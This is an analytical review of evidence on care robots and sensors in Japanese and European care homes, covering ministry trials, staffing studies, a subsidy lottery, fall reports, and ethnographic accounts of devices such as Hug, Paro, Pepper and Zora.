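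Results varied widely in a larger analysis, the health ministry's fiscal 2024 report, which pools 152 facilities that took part from fiscal 2020 onwards. Time spent on direct care and rounds did not fall in 30.3% of them, but fell by more than 30% in 17.1%. Facilities that added more sensors did not consistently save more time. Among the 39 that raised their sensor coverage by up to ten percentage points, 25.6% had no reduction. Among the 30 that raised it by more than 30 points, 43.3% had none, although large reductions were also more common in this group (16.7% compared with 2.6%). The groups are too small to show that adding more sensors makes a reduction less likely, but the figures suggest that the result depends heavily on how a home reorganises its work around the sensors.

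### Falls, injuries and near misses

Falls and injuries were not main outcome measures in the fiscal 2025 trials. After the trial in private homes, managers reported whether the productivity initiative had caused any near misses or accidents between September and December. Four of the 12 homes reported near misses and four reported accidents. The ministry did not publish the number of events, their severity or a figure for the period before the change.

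This wording leaves out the events an evaluation most needs to find. If a resident falls while the only worker on the floor is helping someone else, the manager may attribute the fall to the resident's unsteady legs and leave it out.

In one example that homes reported, a sensor showed an error for a whole day and nobody reset it, because the resident was fairly independent and staff expected the fault to clear by itself. In another, the home had moved care workers to indirect tasks, which left too few people watching the floor, and a resident at risk of falling stood up.

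The interviews include a more serious case, a home in Kawasaki that cut its night shift from two workers to one. Residents noticed that staff were busy and didn't want to bother them, so some got up without pressing the call button, and the home reported that falls had increased. It also said that staff took longer to respond to sensors and calls, and that one person could not cope when several went off together. Nobody could go in the ambulance with a resident who had to go to hospital at night. Neither the time records nor the stress scores would have shown any of this. The home was still considering applying for the relaxed ratio and wanted to keep the new rota either way.

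In the night trial, three or four of the ten facilities reported near misses, and a similar number reported accidents. In one case, a camera system failed to detect that a resident had left the bed, and a worker who came in for another reason found the person sitting on the floor, unhurt. In another, a worker received an alert, saw no movement on the camera image and went to help someone else. A colleague later found the resident on the floor beside the bed. In a third, the alert was correct but the worker was busy. Three minutes later, the resident had walked into the corridor and another resident had helped them into a wheelchair. Better sensors might have prevented the first incident, but the other two depended on how workers interpreted an alert and whether anyone was free to respond.

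A private home in Tochigi Prefecture told the ministry that, with its AI cameras, staff had often discovered residents only after they had fallen. It was working with a manufacturer on a system that would recognise the first signs of getting up. Yet the same home reported that falls had dropped from 61 in 2024 to 37 in 2025. The cameras could still have contributed, since recordings of a fall help staff to understand its cause and prevent the next one, but the drop could also reflect a change in residents. Another home said that accidents and near misses had fallen sharply after it installed monitors, but gave no figures. Comparable counts of falls from all 12 homes, together with the number of resident-days, would have been far more useful than these separate accounts.

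### Analyses for Kanagawa and AMED

Other public bodies have tried to strengthen the evidence. Kanagawa Prefecture commissioned Kanagawa University of Human Services (2025) to analyse data from homes that had introduced robots. The researchers compared results before and after the introduction, first without adjustment and then adjusting for workers' age, sex, height, weight and experience. They also used a fixed-effects analysis, which removes the influence of characteristics that stay the same over time, including unmeasured ones.

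These methods deal with one weakness of the ministry's trials, which is that different workers may have been on duty in different rounds. They cannot remove the effect of changes that reached everyone, such as extra attention from the project team. For communication robots, the researchers instead compared users with non-users. This helps with the problem of timing, but the people who used the robot may have differed from those who did not. The selection of devices also limits the conclusions, because Zenkoukai Research Institute, which recruited the homes, gave priority to devices from companies with a head office or branch in Kanagawa.

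The Japan Agency for Medical Research and Development (AMED), which funds the development of care robots, commissioned the Japan Research Institute (2025) to review the evidence on them. The institute sorted care technologies into categories, compiled what earlier studies had tested for each, and interviewed care providers. It also identified effects that still needed testing and considered how to organise the tests. The review's stated purpose was to build an evidence base for bringing care robots into general use. It appeared 12 years after the government began funding their development.

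### The case for fast trials

The ministry's main argument is that the need is urgent, because the working-age population is shrinking and it wants to improve working conditions while maintaining the quality of care. It revised care fees in 2021 and 2024, and a trial that reports after the next revision cannot influence it. In fiscal 2025 the secretariat finished recruiting in early August, and the ministry published the results the following March. A large randomised trial would have been difficult to plan, run and analyse in that time, and the products might have changed before it ended.

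Practical trials also reveal problems that a laboratory would miss, because they take place in ordinary buildings with ordinary staff. The ministry publishes unfavourable comments along with favourable ones, and much of the criticism in this section draws on the ministry's own publications. A few months in ten homes may be enough to answer questions such as whether night workers get a proper break or whether staff can operate a device at all.

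The ministry uses the results to support larger claims. Its draft plan for labour-saving investment in care (2025) cites the national trials as evidence that record-keeping software and better-timed night visits are effective. The staffing estimates also inform rules for homes that never took part. In its August 2026 slides for the fee committee, the ministry says productivity work makes tasks safer as well as more accurate and efficient, but the trials, which measure efficiency in detail, barely measure safety.

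The trials also missed some of the riskiest hours because all measurements took place on weekdays. On Sundays, the Kawasaki home had no assistants and was short of staff in the evening, and workers had to stay late.

Some of the published data contain obvious mistakes. For the night trial, the ministry gives average overtime of 29.18 hours a month in one year and 136.86 in the other, although more than 80% of workers in both years did less than five hours. To produce the higher average, the 12 to 14 workers with the most overtime would each have needed more than 1,100 hours of overtime in a month, which has at most 744 hours. This error does not invalidate the other results, but it suggests that nobody checked the tables closely before publication.

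The health ministry's trials could have included a comparison group despite their speed. In fiscal 2024, a nursing home in Aichi Prefecture tested monitors and radios, and the ministry's account separates floors that had used monitors for some time from floors that used them only during the trial. The home did not choose the floors at random, but they can at least be compared over the same weeks. The ministry could go further by drawing lots to decide which homes change their working methods in September and which in December. The homes still waiting would serve as the comparison group, and every home would get the equipment within the same fiscal year.

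## Studies of staffing and care quality in subsidised Japanese homes

The uneven spread of robot subsidies has given researchers comparison groups, which the health ministry's trials lacked. Three studies use such groups or follow homes over time, and they disagree about how robots affect staffing. Eggleston and colleagues estimate that robots raised the number of care workers by about a third in 2017. A 2026 preprint, *Impact of adopting care robots on labor outcomes in long-term care*, found that homes that won a subsidy lottery in 2021 had about one fewer care worker that year than homes that lost. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024), in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, compared surveys from 2020 and 2022 and found that homes with more robots had slightly more staff. Only Lee and colleagues measured residents' outcomes, and their method is the least able of the three to show cause and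 effect.

### Subsidy plans as a natural experiment

In the 2017 survey of 857 nursing homes, those with robots had more staff. They were also larger, owned more equipment of other kinds and were more likely to have a human resources manager. After adjusting for such factors, Eggleston and colleagues found about 4% more care workers in homes with robots, a difference that could be due to chance. They could adjust only for what the survey recorded. If homes buy robots because they struggle to recruit, robots will appear to reduce staffing even when they do not.

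To address this problem, the researchers used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects whether a home has a robot but has no other connection with the home's staffing. They chose the number of robots each prefecture planned to subsidise in 2017, divided by the number of nursing homes there. This ranged from zero to 1.16 robots per home, with an average of 0.21. A single home has little influence over its prefecture's plan, so adoption that follows the plan should not reflect that home's own management or recruitment problems.

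The researchers first estimated how strongly the plans predicted adoption. One more planned robot per home raised the probability that a home had a robot by 42.8 percentage points. They then estimated how staffing varied with the part of adoption that the plans predicted.

As a simplified example, suppose one prefecture plans no robots and another plans one for every two homes. Adoption in the second should be about 21 percentage points higher (0.5 × 0.428 = 0.214). If its homes also have about 6% more care workers (0.0595 in natural logarithms), the estimated effect of adoption is 0.0595 ÷ 0.214 = 0.278, which is the study's result for care workers.

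For the method to work, the plans must have a real effect on adoption, and they did. The usual test statistic was 73.5, and researchers normally want at least 10. The plans must also affect staffing only through robots and share no cause with staffing, which no test can fully confirm. A prefecture keen on robots might also have tried harder to recruit care workers, and the fund that paid for robots could pay for recruitment too. Dividing by a small difference in adoption magnifies any such error. In the example, if a recruitment campaign alone had produced the 6% difference, the method would still attribute the whole effect to robots.

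Eggleston and colleagues controlled for income, unemployment, the minimum wage, job vacancies, the projected population in 2040 and other care subsidies. They found no significant differences in labour market conditions between prefectures that subsidised robots and those that did not, and the plans for 2016 gave similar results. By 2019, 43 of the 47 prefectures had robot subsidies, so in 2017 prefectures may have differed mainly in how early they introduced them. With only 47 prefectures, however, a test could miss important differences. Municipalities also ask homes about their intentions before drawing up the plans, so the plans partly reflect local demand for robots.

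The estimate for care workers depends heavily on the control variables. With no controls, it was −0.469, with a 95% interval from about −1.20 to 0.27. With controls for prefecture and fixed features of the home, such as type and location, it was −0.045. It became clearly positive only when the researchers also controlled for the number of residents and their care needs. This adjustment is sensible because a home with more residents needs more staff, but it makes the result depend more on the statistical model than the result of a lottery would.

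### The size of the increase

The study measures staff in natural logarithms, so a coefficient of *b* means that a robot multiplies the number of staff by e^*b*. The coefficient for care workers is 0.278, and e^0.278 is about 1.32, an increase of 32%. Eggleston and colleagues read the coefficient directly as 28%, a shortcut that is accurate only for small coefficients. *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, a summary of the study by Stanford University's Shorenstein APARC, repeats the 28%. The shortcut is least accurate for the largest coefficient, 1.062, which means nearly three times as many non-regular care workers, though the researchers describe it as roughly a doubling.

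| Staff group | Coefficient | Change after conversion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All care workers | 0.278 | +32% | +14% to +53% |
| All nurses | 0.388 | +47% | +15% to +88% |
| Non-regular care workers | 1.062 | +189% | +108% to +301% |
| Non-regular nurses | 0.784 | +119% | +31% to +267% |
| Regular care workers | −0.078 | −8% | −27% to +17% |
| Regular nurses | −0.001 | 0% | −20% to +25% |

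The intervals in the table are calculated from the study's standard errors. Regular employees have open-ended contracts and generally work full-time. Non-regular employees have temporary or more flexible contracts with fewer benefits, and many work part-time. The whole increase was in non-regular employees. The study found no significant effect on regular staff, but the interval includes the loss of a quarter of a home's regular care workers.

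The percentages also do not convert consistently into numbers of workers. An average home had 42 care workers, about 12 of them non-regular. Multiplying the 12 non-regular workers by 2.89 adds 23 people, whereas a 32% increase in all care workers adds 13. Separate estimates on a logarithmic scale do not have to add up, but a gap this large is a good reason not to apply them literally to any one home.

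Robots also made managers 26 percentage points less likely (interval 2 to 50) to describe staff retention as a problem. The estimated effect on actual turnover among care workers was not significant.

The study has no data on falls, injuries, pressure ulcers or restraints, so its findings are not evidence about residents' health. It used the number of residents and their care needs only as control variables. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that quality may have improved because homes with robots had more nurses per resident, but that inference is weak because the survey did not record how many hours the nurses worked. The headline of Shorenstein APARC's summary, that robots eased shortages without diminishing care quality, goes further than the data. The summary also describes a comparison of "staffing trends", but the researchers compared staffing levels in a single year and could not follow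 individual homes over time.

### The 2021 subsidy lottery

In 2021 a metropolitan prefecture used a lottery to decide which care homes could receive a robot subsidy. The preprint covers 200 residential facilities, of which 72 won and 128 lost. Its researchers linked the lottery records to a national database of care services and followed staffing from 2020 to 2023.

The winners were chosen at random, so they should not have differed systematically from the losers in their management or recruitment problems. The two groups' main staffing figures were similar in 2020. All the homes were in one prefecture, so differences in local policy should not have affected the comparison.

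The researchers compared how much each group changed from its starting point. For example, if winners had gone from 40 care workers to 39.5 and losers from 40 to 40.6, the difference in change would be −1.1. The actual difference in 2021 was −1.11 care workers, with a 95% interval from −2.20 to −0.01. The gap narrowed in 2022 and 2023.

This is weak evidence of a reduction, because the interval only just excludes zero and the result is one of 12 comparisons (four outcomes over three years). If robots had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 46% (1 − 0.95^12). The true probability is different because staffing measures from the same home are correlated.

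The other outcomes changed little. Weekly hours rose slightly more among winners, and their share of part-time staff fell slightly more. The number of care workers on night shifts stayed the same among winners and rose slightly among losers.

The lottery shows the effect of winning a subsidy, not the effect of using a robot. Winners might not buy or use the robot, and losers might pay for one themselves. If 80% of winners and 30% of losers had used robots, winning would have changed the behaviour of only half the homes, and the effect of using a robot would be twice as large, at about −2.2 care workers (−1.11 ÷ 0.5). These percentages are invented because the preprint uses eligibility for the subsidy as a stand-in for adoption. The gap may have narrowed because losers later acquired robots or because winners started hiring again, or the 2021 result may have been a chance fluctuation.

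None of the four outcomes concerns residents, although the same lottery could have provided unusually good evidence on safety. If each home had 60 residents and one serious injury occurred per 10,000 resident-days, there would be about 158 serious injuries a year in the winning homes and 280 in the losing homes. That would probably be enough to detect an increase of about a third, provided that injury rates did not vary too widely between homes.

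### Homes surveyed in 2020 and 2022

Lee and colleagues, three of the four researchers who conducted the 2017 study, ran their own surveys of nursing homes in early 2020 and in 2022. They asked about robots, staffing, management and the quality of care, and in 2022 they also asked about the tasks robots performed. *Labour Economics* published the study in 2025.

The staffing differences were small. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, a US think tank, the researchers report that 10% more robots were associated with 0.24% more employees and about 0.3% more caregivers. The relationship was strongest for monitoring devices, of which homes had 7.7 on average in 2020. Homes with twice as many had about 3% more caregiving staff, or 1.2 people. The increase was again concentrated among non-regular staff. According to the Kellogg Institute at the University of Notre Dame, where the lead author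 works, robots were associated with higher demand for part-time, less experienced employees and lower demand for more experienced ones.

Homes with more robots, especially monitoring devices, also reported less use of restraints and fewer pressure ulcers, which are sores caused by lying or sitting in one position for too long. The best available figures come from a second-hand summary by another US think tank, ITIF. *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024) reports 26% fewer pressure ulcers, 7% fewer night-time falls and 3% fewer full-time care workers. ITIF does not state how many additional robots these differences correspond to, or how uncertain they are, so a home cannot use the 26% figure to predict the effect of a new sensor.

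The devices might plausibly help. A sensor that reports when someone gets up gives staff an alternative to tying the person down or using bed rails to keep them in. Staff could use time saved on lifting or rounds to turn residents who cannot move themselves. However, a home that has decided to stop using restraints may buy sensors as part of that effort, along with extra training and closer supervision. A study would then attribute the effects of the whole effort to the sensors.

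Lee and colleagues could not separate these explanations because they had neither a lottery nor an instrumental variable. They adjusted for the characteristics of homes and their surroundings, including COVID-19, but a new manager who bought robots and improved care at the same time would still make the robots look effective. Eggleston and colleagues describe these results as correlational in their later paper. ITIF nevertheless presents them as causal, stating that robots improved productivity, revenue and quality of care.

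### Mobility robots and falls

Lee and colleagues also found more falls in homes with mobility robots, the only sign of harm to residents in the three studies. They suggest that problems can arise when vulnerable residents use new technology to become more mobile. They cover the finding in two sentences of the brief for the Cato Institute, without giving the size of the increase or reporting whether anyone was injured.

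Falls can increase even when a robot makes walking safer, because residents may walk more. For example, a resident who walks for 10 minutes a day and falls once in every 10,000 minutes of walking would fall once in 1,000 days. If the resident walks for 30 minutes a day with a robot and falls half as often per minute, they would fall once in about 667 days, which is 50% more often. Whether the extra walking is worth the extra falls depends on the injuries and on how much the resident values walking, which a count of falls does not measure.

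The type of resident could also explain the link. Homes with many residents who can still stand have more reason to buy walking aids, and those residents have more chances to fall than people who never stand. Eggleston and colleagues likewise count toileting and bathing aids as mobility robots. In their 2017 data, bathing aids were the most common device in the category, present in 2.9% of homes, compared with less than 1% for indoor walking aids. If the later sample was similar, some of the extra falls may have happened in bathrooms, with no walking robot involved.

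ITIF reports a lower rate of night-time falls, which is compatible with this finding. Most of the robots were monitoring devices, which could prevent falls at night while mobility robots were associated with more falls during the day. An average across all robots could therefore look reassuring even if one type was causing injuries. To check for this, an evaluation would have to record which device a resident was using at the time of each fall, and how long residents used each device on days when nobody fell.

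### Why the staffing results differ

The studies' different periods explain at most some of the disagreement. In 2017 only 26% of the surveyed homes had a robot. By 2022 almost three-quarters reported having at least one, according to Experience Life's *Pumping Irony Can Robots Rescue Our Nursing Homes*. Early buyers may have used robots differently from later ones. But the surveys by Lee and colleagues cover the same pandemic years as the lottery, and they point towards more staff rather than fewer.

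Differences between devices are harder to rule out. A sensor might let a home avoid hiring for the night shift, while a lifting machine might replace the second worker needed to move a resident. The lottery results for night staff fit the idea about sensors, but the difference was small and the preprint does not separate the homes by device. Its researchers call for more detailed information on the robots. Monitoring devices were the most common type in both other studies, so any difference in the mix of devices would have to come from the lottery homes.

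Part-time work offers a better explanation for the large increase in 2017. If a home replaces one person on 40 hours a week with two on 20, it has an extra employee but no extra care. If regular staff work 40 hours and non-regular staff 20, the average home, with 30 regular and 12 non-regular care workers, provides 1,440 hours of work a week. With 24 of each, it would provide the same hours but employ 48 people, or 14% more. That outcome lies at the edge of the study's margins of error. The central estimate of 32% would be harder to explain this way. Unless the new part-timers worked very short weeks, a home with 55 care workers would have to cut its regular staff from 30 to 17 to keep hours constant, which is a bigger drop than the study's interval allows.

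Other results also suggest that hours rose by less than the number of employees. Robots had no significant effect on revenue growth, so it is unclear how homes would have paid for a third more care. In the 2021 version of their study, Eggleston and colleagues found that robots lowered the monthly wages of regular nurses, possibly because the nurses worked fewer night hours. In the later paper, they accept that full-time-equivalent staffing may not have changed.

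The lottery results may show the same process in reverse. A home that goes from 20 care workers on 30 hours a week to 19 on about 31.6 has one fewer employee but the same total working time. The estimates for winning homes, which show slightly longer hours and a lower share of part-timers, are consistent with this but too imprecise to confirm it. Robots may therefore have changed the kind of contract homes offered, in different directions at different times, without much effect on the total amount of care.

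The studies also describe different homes. An instrumental variable measures the effect only on homes whose decision to buy a robot depended on the subsidy. The lottery covers homes in one metropolitan prefecture that sought a subsidy. Lee and colleagues rely on homes that chose to answer a survey about robots. These homes seem to have been unusually well equipped, since even in 2025 fewer than half of the residential services in the health ministry's survey had monitoring devices, although that survey included small group homes. Much of their comparison is also between homes with a few devices and homes with many, whereas the 2017 study compares homes with robots to homes without them.

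These differences do not fully explain why the 2017 estimate and the lottery result disagree. If the lottery homes also had about 42 care workers, and winning raised the share with a robot by only ten percentage points, the 2017 estimate would predict 1.3 more care workers per winning home in 2021. But the upper end of the lottery's interval is just below zero. A larger effect of winning on adoption would widen the gap. Either the 2017 effect did not apply to these homes or the estimate is too high. The second is more likely because the estimate depends so much on the control variables.

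The lottery deserves more weight as evidence of cause, because chance rather than policy decided which homes received the offer. Even so, it gives little support to plans for large staff cuts. In a home with 42 care workers, a loss of 1.11 workers is less than 3% of the workforce. If winning changed the behaviour of only half the homes, the loss in those homes would be about 5%. Both figures are well short of the 10% cut that the relaxed staffing ratio allows.

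## What staff experienced in Japanese care homes

Staffing figures reveal little about what it is like to work with a robot or why a home stops using one. The fullest account comes from James Wright, an anthropologist who spent seven months in a Japanese nursing home while it tried a lifting machine, a robot seal and a humanoid, none of which it kept. In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), he argues that such machines change care workers' tasks without reducing their workload. In surveys, care workers are more favourable to technology in general, but many of the devices that staff accepted easily were simple, such as headsets and tablets.

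### The home and the engineers

Wright gives the home the pseudonym Sakura. It is in Kanagawa Prefecture and is a publicly funded nursing home of the most common type in Japan. According to a 2019 article by Wright, it had 37 care staff and 80 residents, whose average age was 89. Almost all the residents had dementia or a significant physical disability, and more than half used wheelchairs.

He also spent three months with engineers at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, which ran the government's project for developing care robots. He told the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, in *Robots Aren't the Solution to Elder Care*, that he knew of only one visit the engineers made to a care home in that time. Not all of them shared the government's optimism. *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won't Save Japan* (Marshall, 2023) quotes one who said, "I don't know whether robots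 are a practical solution".

Wright says he began his doctorate "quite naively optimistic" about robots and changed his mind when he saw them in use, so he is less likely to have set out to find failures.

### Hug

Staff at Sakura lifted residents by hand, and many did not use slings. According to Marshall, each resident who needed lifting had to be lifted eight times a day. Allison, in a review of *Robots Won't Save Japan*, reports 400 lifts a day, which would mean about 50 such residents. She writes that 58% of workers had back problems, while Marshall reports that 86% complained of back pain. Either figure made a lifting machine look like the easiest robot to justify.

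Care workers rejected Hug almost immediately. They thought it looked frightening and expected residents to dislike it. When they tried it with residents, a couple found it uncomfortable and others said it was fine, but the workers concluded it was not safe. They also wanted to care with their own hands. One thought Hug moved older people around "like a piece of luggage", Wright recalls in a conversation with another anthropologist, Jason Danely, in *Relatives and Robots*.

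Staff could not leave Hug in a corridor or bedroom, because a resident might trip over it or press a button by mistake. They had to fetch it before lifting a resident and put it away afterwards.

Each trial at Sakura lasted six weeks, which may have been too short for staff to get used to Hug. In the timing study described earlier, staff new to the machine still used it for only a minority of transfers in the fifth week, while an experienced home used it for almost all. With more practice, workers at Sakura might also have become faster. But practice would not have created storage space, and it might not have changed their view that lifting by machine was disrespectful. The experienced home shows that not all Japanese care workers share this view, though it may have kept Hug for so long because its staff never objected strongly.

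### Paro

Staff expected Paro to need the least attention, and at first they and many residents liked it, but difficulties began after a few days. One man found the zip on its underside and tried to take off the fur covering its machinery. Staff thought this was dangerous and moved Paro to a table he could not reach from his wheelchair.

A woman with dementia, whom Wright calls Ito, became very attached to Paro. She took it to her room, put it to bed, talked to it and often cried. Eventually she refused to eat or sleep unless it was beside her. Some staff thought the robot was good for her, while others worried that it was making her dementia worse by encouraging her to withdraw from other people. The staff decided to limit residents' time with Paro and to watch them while they had it, and quite often they put it out of reach.

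### Pepper

Pepper is about four feet tall, with a wheeled base and a touchscreen on its chest. Its maker, SoftBank, advertised it as able to read emotions, but Sakura used it mainly to lead upper-body exercises. The manager also wanted it to sing local songs or the national anthem, but he could not choose the songs on the trial model.

Residents were interested in Pepper but did not follow its instructions. People at the back could not see it properly, and many could not make out its high-pitched voice. A care worker therefore had to stand next to it, copy its movements and repeat its words. Pepper also sometimes broke down, and it needed Wi-Fi, which the home barely had.

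In Gulf Today's *AI is coming for our aging parents ready or not* (2026), a columnist describes seeing the same arrangement years later in another Japanese facility, where Pepper, by then out of production, led a class while a human handler did the same motions beside it. Businesses outside care were disappointed too. According to a figure the podcast's host cites from Wright's book, 85% of Japanese businesses did not renew their Pepper leases in 2018.

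### The work that robots added

Sakura's manager decided that none of the three robots had saved enough labour, according to Allison. Each created tasks that the engineers had not always thought of as work.

| Robot | Intended job | Extra work for staff |
|---|---|---|
| Hug | Lifting residents | Fetching it, positioning the resident on it, cleaning it and putting it away |
| Paro | Comforting and occupying residents | Supervising its use, limiting residents' time with it and moving it out of reach |
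| Pepper | Leading exercises | Wheeling it out, explaining every day what it was, restarting it and repeating what it said |

Wright did not time these tasks, but he says even a few minutes an hour mattered to workers who were already running along corridors to answer calls. Three minutes an hour would be 24 minutes in an eight-hour shift, almost as much as the increase in direct care that the health ministry reported from its 2025 trial in private homes.

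Wright argues more broadly that the robots changed the skills staff used. Getting a room of people with dementia to exercise takes judgement, humour and knowledge of each person. When Pepper led the session, the worker only had to copy it. Lifting someone with Hug involved less touching and talking, and more pressing buttons and moving equipment. He sums this up in the 2019 article by saying that the robots "displaced rather than replaced human labor".

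He suggests that widespread use of such robots would require bigger homes with less skilled, lower-paid staff. Employers could then hire more migrants who speak little Japanese, although some politicians had promoted robots as a way to avoid immigration. This is a prediction, and he did not see it happen at Sakura. Evidence from the care company Benesse supports part of it. Its researchers said that migrant workers found it easier to type records than to write Japanese characters by hand, and that their Japanese colleagues no longer had to correct handwritten notes. But the technology made skilled work easier for migrants, and the work still required skill.

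Lee and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Wright. In the homes they surveyed, care workers put more effort into "human touch" tasks as robots took over a larger share of other tasks. Both accounts could be correct, since Wright watched the first weeks with three machines that the home he studied then gave up, while many of the robots in the surveys were monitoring devices that homes had kept. However, Wright observed the division of work directly, whereas Lee and colleagues relied on what homes reported, and managers answering a questionnaire could easily overlook tasks such as moving Hug out of a corridor.

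### Residents' views and lessons for design

*Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (Hundt, 2024) reviews the book from a roboticist's standpoint. Hundt accepts most of its criticism of the machines. He adds that Hug could cause traffic jams in corridors, did not allow for differences between people's bodies, and left less room for the joking and gossip that usually go with a lift. His main objection is that the book describes how residents behaved without examining their own views, although almost everyone in such a home is disabled.

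In Hundt's example, staff who disliked Ito's attachment to Paro saw it as a symptom, but he suggests other explanations. Noise and bright light can overwhelm people with dementia and autistic people, and some care home residents are autistic without a diagnosis. Stroking Paro may have calmed Ito, and taking it to her room may have been an acceptable way to escape a crowded dining room. If so, removing the robot and pressing her to socialise would have taken away a source of relief.

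Hundt does not claim to know what Ito felt, and even if his explanations are right, a woman of her age who will not eat without a robot is at risk whenever it breaks down or a trial ends. Evaluators could have recorded what she ate and how she slept before, during and after the trial, and asked her, as far as her dementia allowed, what she wanted. Without that evidence, neither Hundt nor the worried staff can show whether Paro did her more good than harm.

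Hundt recommends that designers put the needs of care recipients first and draw on the views of disabled people. He also wants researchers to compare each robot with non-robotic alternatives over the short and long term. Such a comparison would have been useful at Sakura, where the alternative to Hug might have been a sling that staff were willing to use, and the alternative to Paro might have been a quieter room.

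Hundt also argues that hopes for future machines do not justify buying the present ones. He acknowledges that computer vision took decades to become practical, and that better motors, batteries and software could solve some of the problems Wright saw. Some useful parts of care may also be hard to automate. For example, care workers often notice a subtle change in a resident's behavior before a health crisis, while they are doing other work.

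Hundt cites interviews with Japanese roboticists who wanted to work with older people but whose organisations denied them the resources, so the gap between engineers and care homes does not always come from indifference.

### Other Japanese homes

Gabriele Vogt and Anne-Sophie König visited four care homes in early 2019, usually for half a day each. They found a similar pattern, although they interviewed managers and not care workers (*Robotic devices and ICT in long-term care in Japan*, 2021).

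A home in Yokohama had given up its powered exoskeletons because even a trained worker needed at least 30 minutes and a colleague's help to put one on. It had also used Pepper at its reception desk until visitors objected, and the robot now stood around the corner under a grey blanket. The home was pleased with its headsets, which let staff talk to each other hands-free.

A home in Kyoto had bought Resyone, the bed that turns partly into a wheelchair. Its surface was slippery, so residents could slide down as it changed shape, and staff still had to hold them in place. Staff had started covering the surface with a blanket, which reduced the sliding but could get caught in the mechanism. Because this hazard came from a sensible adjustment by staff, a test of the bed as sold would not reveal it, nor would an accident count if nobody had yet been hurt.

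Staff responses to cleaning robots differed between the two studies. Sakura eventually adopted robot vacuum cleaners because staff did not want to clean the floors, but workers in Kyoto were reluctant to use theirs. Vogt and König thought that residents might trip over them. The Kyoto director blamed the reluctance on her staff's age. At Sakura, however, the workers who rejected Hug used iPads for their records, so a general dislike of technology does not explain why they rejected it.

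### What surveys of staff add

A 2018 survey of about 1,000 care workers by the recruitment service Helpman Japan was more positive. Vogt and König report that 52.3% of those in workplaces with robots or information technology were satisfied with their jobs, compared with 45.6% elsewhere. The overall average of 49.5% implies that roughly 580 respondents worked in places with the technology, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 0.4 to 13 percentage points. Satisfaction was particularly high with transfer aids, including the wearable kind that the Yokohama home had abandoned.

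Vogt and König think the survey suggests that technology makes workers more satisfied. But employers that can afford the technology may also pay better or have more staff, and workers who disliked a device may have left.

Oh (2026), in *Resistance to ICT and Robotic Technologies Among Care Workers*, surveyed nursing homes in the Kansai region in January 2023, sending three questionnaires to each of 500 homes and receiving 548 replies. About 18% of respondents showed some resistance to information technology, and more than half doubted that they could operate it well. More resistant respondents reported a lower quality of working life and were more likely to want to leave. The survey cannot show whether the technology made workers unhappy or whether unhappy workers were less willing to accept it.

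Resistance was higher among workers who had poor computer skills or were anxious about change, and Oh recommends training. But it was also higher among workers who were more open to innovation and those who felt safer speaking up at work. If nobody in a home objects to a robot, it may therefore be because staff are afraid to complain.

Staff's stated preferences for robots may also differ from their reactions to using them. *Nursing Staff's Perspectives of Care Robots for Assisted Living Facilities* (Trainum, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 15 studies that gathered staff opinions before a robot was developed. Nursing staff wanted help with heavy physical work and had mixed feelings about robots for social tasks. At Sakura, by contrast, workers rejected the lifting machine most strongly and initially welcomed the robot seal. Only two of the 15 studies took place in Asia, so culture could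 explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that staff who are asked about a hypothetical lifting robot do not have to deal with practical problems such as storing it.

### A robot meant to comfort staff

Lovot, a small robot on wheels with a warm body, moves around by itself and seeks people's attention. Researchers tested whether it could support care staff in Noto, a region hit by an earthquake and floods in 2024. *Nonverbal AI-Based Communication Robot for Staff in Disaster-Affected Care Facilities* (Matsumoto, 2026) reports results for 49 workers in two facilities. After two weeks without Lovot, each unit had it for two weeks, went without it for two, and then repeated the cycle.

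Workers' wellbeing did not measurably improve. The median score on the WHO-5 questionnaire was 60 out of 100 in all five phases, and health-related quality of life and positive mental health did not change significantly either. The study was too small to rule out a benefit, and a COVID-19 outbreak interrupted it in one unit. Workers rated their health-related quality of life at a median of 0.95 out of 1 at the start, which left little room for improvement. Molten, a sports and healthcare company, part-funded the work but had no role in the design or reporting.

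The researchers recorded no adverse events caused by the robot. However, staff in the short-stay unit did not dismiss the possibility of collisions with it, giving a median answer of 3 on a five-point scale. The study did not measure the effect on residents, some of whom could walk into the areas where Lovot moved. Staff had to launder its clothes, disinfect it and keep it on its charger for at least eight hours a day, but the study did not measure how much time they spent on this work.

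### How far the findings extend

One home can show how a robot creates work, but not how often this happens. Wright also interviewed managers and staff at several other homes that had bought care robots, and representatives of robot companies. He found substantial evidence that use had largely stopped within a few months. In the health ministry's 2025 survey, by contrast, most buyers of transfer aids still used them, but most of these buyers had hanging hoists, which are not much like Hug.

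Wright's conclusions about Hug and Pepper also apply poorly to monitoring devices, which few buyers have given up. A sensor under a mattress does not block a corridor, have to be explained to residents every morning, or replace the touch involved in lifting someone. Lee and colleagues found that the link between robots and staff retention was strongest for monitoring devices. Wright told Tech Won't Save Us that software for predicting falls could be helpful.

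Part of his argument still applies to sensors, because their alerts create work and they distance workers from residents when they replace visits. But the harm may fall on residents rather than workers. Workers noticed immediately when Hug was in their way, but they may never learn what they missed by skipping a visit. Continued use is therefore good evidence that a sensor suits the staff, but much weaker evidence that it is safe for residents.

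## Talking robots and robot pets in European care homes

European studies of companion robots ran for much longer than the six-week trials at Sakura, and a British trial of robot pets had a comparison group. Care workers in the Netherlands and Germany thought talking robots cheered residents up, but running the robots took staff time. In the British trial, psychiatric symptoms fell in homes with robot cats and dogs and rose slightly in homes without them. That result is uncertain because the pandemic disrupted the trial and the staff who rated the symptoms knew which homes had the pets.

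### Zora in Dutch nursing homes

Zora is a humanoid robot, 57 centimetres tall, that walks, dances, talks and leads games. It combines the Nao robot from SoftBank, the maker of Pepper, with software from the Belgian company Zorabots. Huisman and Kort (2019), in *Two-Year Use of Care Robot Zora in Dutch Nursing Homes*, followed its use at 15 locations of 14 care organisations in the Utrecht region. A regional association of care providers started the project in 2015. Each location received a robot and decided how to use it.

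The researchers interviewed 15 board members and managers and 20 care workers, attended the project leaders' regular meetings, and gave staff a questionnaire in 2016 and again in 2017. Students observed 39 group activities with 245 participants. They scored each resident's mood from −5 to +5 and involvement from −1 to +5, starting 15 minutes before the activity and ending at least 15 minutes after it.

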